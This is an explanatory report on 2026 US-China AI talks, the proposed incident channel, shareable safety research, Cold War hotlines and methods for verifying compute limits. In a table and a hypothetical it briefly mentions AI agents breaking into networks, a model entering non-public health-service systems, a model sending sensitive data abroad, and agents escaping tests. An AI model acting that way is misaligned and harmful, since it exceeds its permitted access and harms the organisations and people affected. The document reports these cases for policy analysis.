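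The talks had no published agenda beyond risks and benefits. Both governments seemed to want the talks, but perhaps for different reasons. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Bessent emphasised the risks, and said the New York talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state actors in cyber or biological attacks. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios quickly ruled out expanding the talks into global governance.

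A third commitment could become relevant to AI. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an autonomous drone malfunctioned near a Chinese warship, American officers might want to use the military line rather than the AI one. The September announcements did not cover how the two lines would work together.

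Attaching AI to the trade talks has practical advantages. The New York meeting was the eighth round of those talks, so the teams already knew each other, and they had to keep meeting because their tariff truce was about to expire. The presidents extended it to January 10, 2027. The delegations' leaders were also better matched than in Geneva, since both sides sent senior economic officials. But Bessent and He are not AI specialists, and it is unclear how many attended. If the truce collapsed, officials might also cancel the next round, and the AI talks with it, just when mistrust made a warning channel most useful.

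### Does the incident channel work yet?

The governments announced a channel but no duty to use it. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that, as of October 3, a week after the summit, Bessent still "plans to propose" a process for notifying each other when something goes wrong with AI, and thinks Beijing will agree. The presidents most likely approved the idea of a channel and left its rules for later.

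Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The dialogue was supposed to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, but did not say it was open.

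A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either government should do after a warning. China's summary of the dialogue did not list the subjects Bessent expected to discuss. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

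The definition of an incident would make a large difference. In September Bessent proposed covering national security events. In November he spoke more broadly of serious incidents involving a country's own models. Several events from 2026 might qualify under one description but not the other:

| Event | A national security event? | A serious incident involving a country's own models? |
|---|---|---|
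| OpenAI's agents attack the company Hugging Face | Debatable, because the target was a private company | Yes |
| An OpenAI model enters non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service | Perhaps for Australia, but not clearly for China | Probably, though OpenAI found no sign that it reached individual patients' records |
| Kimi, a Chinese model, sends sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic | Probably for China | Yes |
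| Criminals attack British companies using open-weight models | Debatable, because the victims are in a third country | Unclear, because the developer no longer controls the copies |

The Kimi incident, which Brown says Bessent described on *The Axios Show*, also complicates the idea that the country with the faulty model should warn the other. The model and the data were Chinese, but an American company received the data, so the Americans might have known about the incident before the Chinese government did. A rule that covered only a country's own models would not have required them to report it.

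American officials also cannot warn China about an incident until they hear of it. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and the reports go to a state emergency office. Federal reviews of models were still voluntary, as Bessent said in the interview that Brown reported. Suppose a company in San Francisco discovered that its agents had broken into a Chinese power company. It could obey California's deadline and still leave the US government unaware for two weeks, unless someone's life was in immediate danger. Dividing oversight between the states and the federal government therefore makes a promise to warn China promptly harder to keep. A federal rule requiring developers to report such incidents within hours would solve most of the problem without having to replace the state laws.

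Public reports also do not establish whether the next session of the dialogue took place. The governments had set no separate date for it by November 17. American officials might count the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen two days later as that session, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. But it lasted an hour and also covered trade and Taiwan, so it could hardly have included a detailed exchange about testing models. The governments may have held a separate session without announcing it, or they may have missed the deadline.

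It is also unclear whether either government has sent a message through the incident channel, or even tested it. A government may reasonably want to keep the details of a warning secret, but it could publish the name of the responsible office and a general definition of an incident. That would reveal very little and would help companies know when to call.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met on November 19, 2026, for the third time that year, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. Their public opening remarks were warm and did not focus on AI. Trump talked about Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and American farmers, and told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

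Bessent claimed in a television interview the next day that there was a new agreement on AI. He said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

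The official Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), differs in several ways:

| | Bessent | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Whose position it is | Both presidents agreed | Xi said that the two countries should do this |
| What it covers | Military decisions | AI in general |
| What it requires | A person's involvement, and no autonomy in major military actions | AI that always remains under human control |
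| How to achieve it | Not explained | More communication and coordination on safety risks |

The two accounts are compatible. A requirement that AI always remain under human control presumably covers military AI, so Chinese officials could accept Bessent's version without changing their position. But Xinhua does not report an agreement about military decisions, or mention the dialogue or the incident channel. It does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", so its account was not limited to Xi's own statements. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is firmer evidence of a shared commitment because both governments published it.

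Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that people should be involved in "any" military decision, and later that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. The first version would cover the guns on many warships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would react too slowly, but the second probably would not. The second might even allow a commander to launch a thousand drones that choose their own targets, since a person would have started the operation.

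In its narrow form, the promise would be easy to keep, because neither army is likely to want software to start a war by itself. It could be useful if it led the two armed forces to agree on what human involvement means. Without an agreed definition, the promise might make an accident harder to explain. If China believed an American officer approved every major attack, it would be less willing to believe that an AI system had launched one by mistake. The promise therefore makes a working incident channel more important.

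Ng lists improved communication about AI risks among the results of the earlier summits, but the disputes over chips remained. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How does the record measure up?

An agreement is more likely to be a working arrangement than a friendly statement if it creates specific duties, named officials are responsible for it, those officials keep meeting, and someone behaves differently as a result.

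| Commitment | Specific duty | Named officials | Repeated meetings | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | No | Yes, but the two countries stopped signing the same statements | None clearly due to it |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | No | Yes | No | None visible |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Yes, but without a definition of control | Only the presidents | No known follow-up | Probably none needed |
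| AI dialogue, 2026 | To meet again by or in November | Bessent and He led the first round | One round in September, and the next unconfirmed | None visible |
| Incident channel, 2026 | To set it up, but no published duty to use it | None for the channel itself | Not applicable | No reported use |
| Military AI, 2026 | Yes, according to Bessent | No | Presidents due to meet in December | Too early to know |

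The United States and China have agreed least on specific duties. The clearest was to hold another exchange by the end of November, and even that had no announced date. The lack of detail is partly deliberate. Bessent never presented the channel as a treaty, and the Brookings writers argue that detailed commitments should wait until the two sides trust each other more. But the two governments do not need trust to settle in advance what a warning should contain and who will answer it, and they have more reason to do so if they expect to disagree.

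The 2026 talks do better on named officials, since Bessent and He have the authority to speak for their governments and a continuing reason to deal with each other. However, the people who lead negotiations may not be the ones who would answer an urgent warning at any hour. Bessent's prominence is also a risk, because much of what is known about the American position comes from his interviews and speeches. It is unclear which part of the US government would take over if he left office.

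Repeated meetings are the greatest improvement. After the Geneva talks, officials went 28 months without another AI dialogue. In 2026 the presidents met three times in about six months, with AI on the agenda each time, and their officials held at least one round of talks. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stable relations more durable. Officials have not confirmed the November session, which makes this interpretation less convincing.

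There is little sign so far that the agreements have changed what either country does. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, two months after the Beijing summit, and the United States tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. No commitment covered either action. According to Brown, Bessent said on *The Axios Show* that the Chinese had come to realise how powerful their open models were, but this was an American official's description of Chinese thinking. The September commitments were also only about ten weeks old by early December, which is little time for new safety practices to appear.

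A working channel would be easier to demonstrate than a change in how companies develop models. The governments could exchange a test message and announce that it had arrived. At Miami they could also name the offices responsible and publish a shared definition of an incident. This would fill most of the gaps in the September agreement without requiring either country to slow AI development.

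## Which safety work can rivals share without helping each other compete?

Neither government would learn anything about the other's AI from a test message on the incident channel. They could learn a great deal from other joint safety work, and some of it could improve a rival's models. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes harmful answers less likely. It also makes models more useful, and so easier to sell.

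### How joint safety work can backfire

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways in which working with a rival could go wrong:

1. The work could make the most capable models everywhere more powerful, because some safety methods also improve performance.
2. It could help the rival catch up, for example by giving its researchers knowledge or computing power they lacked.
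3. It could expose secrets about something other than AI. To study how an AI-enabled cyberattack would affect a power grid, one side might have to describe its grid.
4. It could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a secret way into software that both sides use.

An official who wants to preserve the American lead will worry most about sharing work that helps China catch up, since a method that improves both countries' models equally doesn't change the gap. Someone who fears losing control of AI has reason to worry about equal progress too, because dangerous models would then arrive sooner.

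Rivals have worked around these problems before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental explosion, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. But these devices did not make the weapons more powerful, while many AI safety methods are harder to separate from the technology they are supposed to make safe.

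### Which research is easiest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues apply these four concerns to four areas of research. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | What the countries would work on | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim about a model or a data centre | Inspectors could learn about hardware and security, or a rival could build in a way to fake compliance |
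| Protocols | Written safety procedures, definitions and standards | A country could push standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | Either side could use them to build stronger models, or tamper with them |
| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do and how safely they behave | Test methods could show a rival how to get more out of its models |

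Verification is well suited to sharing because a checker can often confirm a claim the other side has already made, without looking for anything new. Protocols are also suitable because they mostly contain what both sides already know, so neither side has to reveal secrets or access the other's systems.

Sharing evaluation methods can help rivals improve their models, even though measuring a model doesn't itself improve it. Testers who want to know the worst a model could do must find ways to draw out its full ability, and the same techniques can make it more useful. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A precise test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants a model to have that skill a way to measure progress.

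The researchers ranked the areas by reasoning about each one, not from records of past leaks. The ranking also leaves out benefits, so work in a highly ranked area might do little to prevent a disaster. The areas are also too broad to settle particular cases. Bucknall and colleagues accept that a joint test for biased answers would reveal little, even though it is an evaluation, while a detailed protocol on a national security subject could reveal a lot. A government considering a specific project would do better to ask what it must disclose and how its rival could use that information.

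### Where the two countries already agree

Even safety work that wouldn't help a rival compete will happen only if both governments want it. Saad Siddiqui, who co-led the study of the four areas, also co-led the comparison of American and Chinese documents that found agreement on most major AI risks. Siddiqui and colleagues read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including 16 from companies, line by line in their original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of rule each discussed. Two of them then independently graded the overlap on each topic and discussed differences until they agreed.

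| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
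| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

These grades are judgements, and the researchers did not calculate how often different readers would give the same grade. The American evidence also comes largely from one administration. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's revoked executive order on AI.

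The details behind the "moderate" grade are more useful to a negotiator than the grade itself. Both countries had begun to test models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry, but for different reasons. The Biden order focused on how much more an AI system would help someone make a weapon than the internet alone would. A Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Both governments could therefore truthfully say that they tested for chemical risks, although China's tests counted forbidden answers rather than measuring how much a model helped an attacker. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft, then removed the mention from a later one.

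American documents also covered AI systems that persuade people, copy themselves or evade human control much more extensively. The two countries seem to have moved closer since. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that the same Chinese committee now has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10^26 computing operations. California, New York and Illinois also use that figure.

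Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for AI abilities relevant to national security, and ways to keep dangerous models from non-state actors. They would leave ordinary product safety to standards bodies and the labelling of AI-generated content to industry groups. The other paper puts evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation. The two positions are compatible if officials agree on which dangers to test for and what result is too dangerous, while each side keeps the most revealing parts of its tests private. Such an agreement would be closer to a protocol than to a shared evaluation.

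### Biological tests, model weights and incident reports

A laboratory can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon by giving one group of volunteers the model and another only the internet, then comparing how far each group gets on harmless tasks that need similar skills. Explaining this design to a rival would reveal very little, and would help a country whose tests only count forbidden answers. The questions are more sensitive, because if testers had found that amateurs nearly always fail at one step, questions about that step would show an attacker where help was most valuable. The two countries could therefore share the design, the subjects covered and the danger threshold, but not the questions or the best ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure testing environments that keep test data private. These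 might one day let one country's testers examine the other's model without handing over their questions.

Model weights are awkward to protect jointly, because each government may suspect the other of wanting to steal them. But both would lose if criminals or terrorists stole them, and Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about theft in both countries. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint work on encryption, on standards for secure hardware, and on ways for an outsider to confirm that protections exist without seeing the weights. Countries have written cryptographic standards together for years while keeping their own systems secret. Governments should not exchange descriptions of their own defences or of weaknesses they have found. Even sharing a general standard has the strategic drawback of making a rival's models harder to steal or sabotage. The United States would probably gain more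 at first, since several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models.

Incident reports can reveal the least of the three. A government can say that an AI system has escaped and which networks it is attacking without explaining how the system works. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop at the American standards agency, separates formal notices of this kind from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge. The separation is useful between rivals because a full account of how agents broke out of a test could help someone build agents that are better at breaking out, and an urgent warning can leave that account out.

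### Hotlines that worked and calls that nobody answered

After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow wanted a faster way to communicate. The Soviet embassy had been handing its telegrams to a messenger and hoping he went straight to the Western Union office, according to *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024). In June 1963, the two governments agreed on a direct telegraph link, with an annex covering what to do if the circuit failed. The Federation of American Scientists says the United States wanted to reserve the link generally for emergencies that moved too fast for normal consultation. The two countries used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks, and Ruhl lists the Six Day War of 1967 among the crises.

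The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with smaller and more frequent dangers between American and Soviet ships and aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side would normally give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger the other, share information about incidents through naval attachés, and meet every year to review the results. The first meeting led to a 1973 protocol against simulated attacks on non-military ships. Smith says in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staff handled the talks and kept them out of politics.

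The agreement didn't end the incidents. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We are not hearing about any fiftieth anniversary IncSea celebrations* (2022) describes how the United States accused Soviet forces of six violations in eight days in April 1980, soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American officers complained to the Soviet naval attaché, as the agreement provided, but the head of the US Navy also considered postponing that year's review.

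The United States and China have a presidential hotline, announced in 1998, and a military line, added in 2008. Both have a poor record in crises. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The military line requires 48 hours' notice for a call. It went unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

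Four cases are a small sample, and the public record probably leaves out calls that worked, because governments keep most crisis messages secret. Ruhl mentions one reported success in 2020, when an American general reassured Chinese commanders who feared an attack. But the failures came when relations were at their worst, which is also when an AI accident would be most likely to look like an attack. The International Crisis Group adds that the two countries have unequal interests in reducing risk. China might see little reason to make encounters safer for American ships and aircraft it does not want nearby.

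### Designing an incident channel

Suppose again that AI agents belonging to a company in San Francisco break into the network of a Chinese power company. The two governments would need to have agreed in advance on what triggers a warning, what it contains, who receives it, how fast it must arrive and what happens afterwards.

Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would cover sudden events in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. The break-in would qualify if the agents could cut off electricity, but perhaps not if they only copied files. Chinese officials could mistake either kind of break-in for a deliberate attack, so the trigger should also include any event that the other government might reasonably mistake for one. *When should an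 AI incident trigger an international response* also counts near misses that reveal a risk to other developers or countries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses could go into a monthly report so that they don't bury urgent warnings.

The first message should contain only what the Chinese side needs to protect itself. It would say that American agents had entered the network without authorisation, list the addresses they were using, and explain what the company was doing to stop them and what it didn't yet know. It would not describe the model's training or how the agents had escaped. Elmgren and Koh would also leave out disputes about blame and intelligence gathering.

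They suggest sending warnings to a civilian office that combines diplomats with technical staff. This could be the State Department and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, on the American side, and the Foreign Ministry and the national internet regulator on the Chinese side. The Moscow hotline was for heads of government, and Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1984) records that each side promised to deliver messages to its leader promptly. But blocking a list of network addresses is an engineer's job, so an engineer should see the warning first. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and follow up, support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

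According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the channel agreed in September is supposed to provide prompt notices, but it has no stated deadline. A workable rule might require a notice within one hour of the government learning of an incident, followed by an update within six hours. The warning should be in writing, as on the original Moscow–Washington hotline, so that the Chinese office could use it without anyone deciding whether taking an American call was politically acceptable. An automatic receipt would show that the warning had arrived.

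Technical staff from both countries could review the incident about a month later and correct the procedure. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* includes such reviews in its plan for a standing dialogue, along with shared definitions and routine exchanges. The plan is based partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that this agreement borrowed much from the 1972 agreement but left out the signalling system that American and Soviet ships had used. An AI channel without an agreed message format would have the same gap.

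Ruhl also proposes that each country announce major training runs, by analogy with a 1971 US-Soviet agreement that covered planned missile launches. The comparison is weak because radar operators could mistake a test launch for an attack, but nobody would mistake a training run for one. Announcing a training run would also show a rival how fast the country's AI development was moving.

More seriously, a government could attack deliberately and then report an accident, so the recipient should check the explanation before accepting it. A warning that includes working instructions for stopping the agents is more believable, because sending it would ruin a real attack. Governments may also stay silent to avoid embarrassment. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to be voluntary, which makes it easier to agree on but leaves the sender free to say nothing. Regular "nothing to report" messages would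 help a little, since a government would then have to lie to hide an incident.

### How ambitious should the talks be?

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander wrote the Brookings analysis of what the AI talks should produce, and based their own plan partly on Matt Sheehan's idea of acting in parallel. The competing proposals differ in whether one country's steps would depend on the other's:

| Proposal | What each country would do | Would it depend on the other side? |
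|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Explain how it tests models and reduces their risks | No |
| Sheehan | Act on risks in parallel with the other | No |
| Paul Triolo | Help set up a crisis mechanism and agree on red lines | Yes, for the shared rules |
| Chris McGuire | Accept some limits on its AI | Yes |

MacCarthy and Schonander want a short agenda for talks with China, covering cyberattacks, weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would include ways to make open-weight models more secure, but would not press China to restrict them, because Chinese officials would suspect an attempt to hold their companies back. They also leave out export controls and Chinese access to American models.

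Their plan requires the smallest political commitment, but it isn't the safest by the standards of Bucknall and colleagues, because it centres on testing methods and red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), and evaluations are one of the harder areas to share. Officials would still have to decide which parts of a test to withhold. McGuire's limits on development might require little exchange of research, but each government would need a way to check that the other was complying.

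Exchanging practices also does little for a government that already knows how to be careful but fears falling behind. Sheehan's parallel action has the same weakness, though evidence of a new danger could persuade a doubtful government that restraint is in its own interest. McGuire's approach addresses that fear directly but would require a lot from China. McGuire wants to tighten export controls and keep them out of the talks, so it is hard to see what China would get in return beyond "modest constraints" on American models.

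Triolo's red lines would cover cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. The two governments could probably agree most easily about non-state actors, because a rule against model theft or cyber operations might restrict their own spies. They could set up a crisis mechanism before agreeing on the rest of the list. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that each side might commit to contacting the other about urgent developments between scheduled meetings.

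### What unofficial contacts have produced

American and Chinese scientists have cooperated far more than their governments have. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers from the two countries collaborate more than those from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and it stayed ahead for the rest of the period covered. But Americans write most of their safety papers without any foreign co-author. The figures also leave out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so they can't show whether the recent rivalry has reduced this work.

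China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, argues that cooperation on AI governance research has intensified while official cooperation has broken down. Li wrote before the September agreements and supports the claim by listing meetings and publications, without measuring how much work they involved. The longest-running example is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which is funded by private foundations and has met twelve times since October 2019. Its main product is a glossary, first published in 2024 and updated in January 2026, that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Officials trying to define an "incident" in two languages could use the same method.

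The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading scientists from China and the West five times since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines for AI, including copying itself without human approval, helping to develop weapons and deceiving regulators. A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. Participants included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

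The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came from a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025. It has 88 signatories from 11 countries, including China. Scientists from rival countries agreed on which safety problems most needed work, but agreeing on priorities is easier than sharing results. Their signatures also do not bind any government or company.

Li finds that little of this reaches policymakers. In the United States, the people who attend these dialogues mostly work in separate circles from those who brief Congress on AI, and there is no procedure for passing the glossary's definitions to the American standards agency. Chinese participants are often closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes it harder for foreigners to tell whether they are speaking for themselves. Sullivan values the unofficial talks but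 says they cannot replace contact between governments.

People outside government can prepare questions that officials aren't ready to negotiate. In May 2026 Sun suggested extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and having scholars and retired officers work out which ones. A similar group could draft a definition of the "major military actions" that, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne, AI should not take autonomously.

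## How could each side check that the other keeps its promises?

Even with an agreed definition of "major military actions", each government would wonder whether the other was obeying the rule. Rivals usually want verification, meaning ways for one party to an agreement to find out whether another is keeping it, and the faster it works, the less tempting it is to cheat. How difficult it is depends on the promise:

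| Promise | What the other side has to find out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| To report serious AI incidents | Whether an incident happened that nobody reported | A quiet month and a hidden accident look the same from outside |
| To test models before release | Whether the developer ran honest tests on the model it released | Developers keep models secret, and testers keep questions secret |
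| To keep training runs below a limit | How many chips a country has and what they are computing | Chips can be hidden, and the same chips do permitted work |
| To keep people in charge of major military actions | Whether a person or a program made a decision | A software update can change the answer, and armed forces guard their software |

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rated whether states could verify several kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious effort. They judged that states could already verify an exchange of knowledge about AI risks, if the sender could tolerate some misuse of that knowledge. States could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, such as a testing duty or a training limit, but could after five years. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the paper rated states' ability to verify compliance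 as "very limited" now and only "limited" after five years.

These ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic technical assumptions. One is that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. The political assumptions are more optimistic, since the five years begin only when governments start paying for the work. IFP, a Washington think tank, reported in 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technology, even by optimistic counts.

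### Finding the computers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that a training limit requires two kinds of checking. Inspectors have to confirm that a country is using its declared computers as it says, and that it has no undeclared ones large enough to break the agreement. Without the second check, a country could follow the rules at the sites inspectors visit and train a banned model elsewhere.

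In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect hidden computers to be the harder problem. Satellites can find large data centres without the other country's permission, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The test used public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined government could disguise a site with 10,000 chips or more.

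Electricity use is another clue to hidden AI chips, because they run day and night while most businesses close. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at perhaps 4,000 sites, each using a similar 20 to 40 kilowatts. The province's utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the readings on customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

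A small group of chips could still go unnoticed at a large factory, so inspectors would have to visit some factories at random. If a secret network had about 130 sites, Parshall estimates that fewer than 3,000 visits a year would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one within two years. That is a tenth as many inspections as the American workplace safety agency carries out. If the network had only 13 sites, inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year.

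Estimates based on electricity use depend on trustworthy meters. A government looking for illegal chips in its own country usually has such meters, but a foreign government would have to trust data from the state it suspected. Electricity monitoring is therefore better for policing a country's own companies than for catching a government that cheats.

Inspectors don't need to be certain of success to deter cheating. In the simple rule that Parshall uses, cheating pays only if the chance of getting caught is below:

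gain / (gain + penalty)

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, inspectors need a 90 percent chance. A government that expected a secret model to bring lasting dominance might cheat even if detection were almost certain.

Governments could also track the chips instead of searching for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to an owner. Researchers could probably trace much of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the chips.

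New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all the most advanced processors. Scher and Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that governments could set up a register of chip owners and locations in less than a year. But the register would depend on owners honestly reporting the chips they already had, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count the chips China makes for itself.

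### Looking inside a data centre

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave the building. But they could not tell by looking at a chip whether it was training a banned model or being used to answer customers' questions.

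Devices attached to data-centre equipment could help inspectors tell training from other uses. A power meter can record the rises and falls in electricity use that accompany training. A network tap, which copies data as it passes along a cable, can show what moves between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors can compare it with the operator's account. Scher and Thiergart instead suggest limiting a group of chips to a connection that is fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run with other groups.

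The operator's own records can also be evidence, if inspectors can test them. The process would work roughly as follows:

1. The data centre logs the code, data and results of every job.
2. Inspectors choose some of the jobs at random.
3. A computer that both countries trust runs those jobs again and compares the results.
4. Inspectors add up the computing time in the log and see how much remains unexplained.

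Suppose an operator has falsified 1 percent of its records. If rerunning a job always exposes a false record, an inspector who reruns 300 randomly chosen jobs has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Chip time that a data centre's records don't explain also matters. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If its records explain 95 percent of them, 3.6 million remain. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, that is enough time for about 5 × 10^24 operations. This is too little to break a limit of 10^27 operations, but it is five times the limit of 10^24 that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft describes a coalition led by the United States and China.

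People can reveal things that devices cannot, such as an order to keep a project secret. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews close to ready, but the success of these methods depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. A large secret data centre needs many electricians, technicians and researchers, while a small military project may need only a few carefully chosen people, who may be afraid to speak. The agreement would have to protect employees who talked to foreign inspectors, since their own government might otherwise treat them as spies.

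| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what any site computes | Now |
| Electricity data | Heavy use day and night | Chips at large factories or with their own generators | Now, where the meters are trustworthy |
| Inspections | The number of chips at a known site | What the chips compute | Now |
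| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret plans and orders | Small, loyal groups | Soon, with little preparation |
| Chip register | Owners and locations of declared chips | Chips that owners conceal | Less than a year |
| Remote tracking of chips | Roughly where a chip is | What it computes | 2 to 4 years |
| Secure devices fitted to chips | Whether the work matches the records | Undeclared chips | 2 to 5 years |

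The estimates in years come from Scher and Thiergart, writing in November 2024. They assumed political will comparable to that behind the American response to the September 11 attacks, called their assumptions "very optimistic" and had low confidence in most of the figures. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build some simpler network devices within several months, but new features inside the chips would take years to design and deploy widely.

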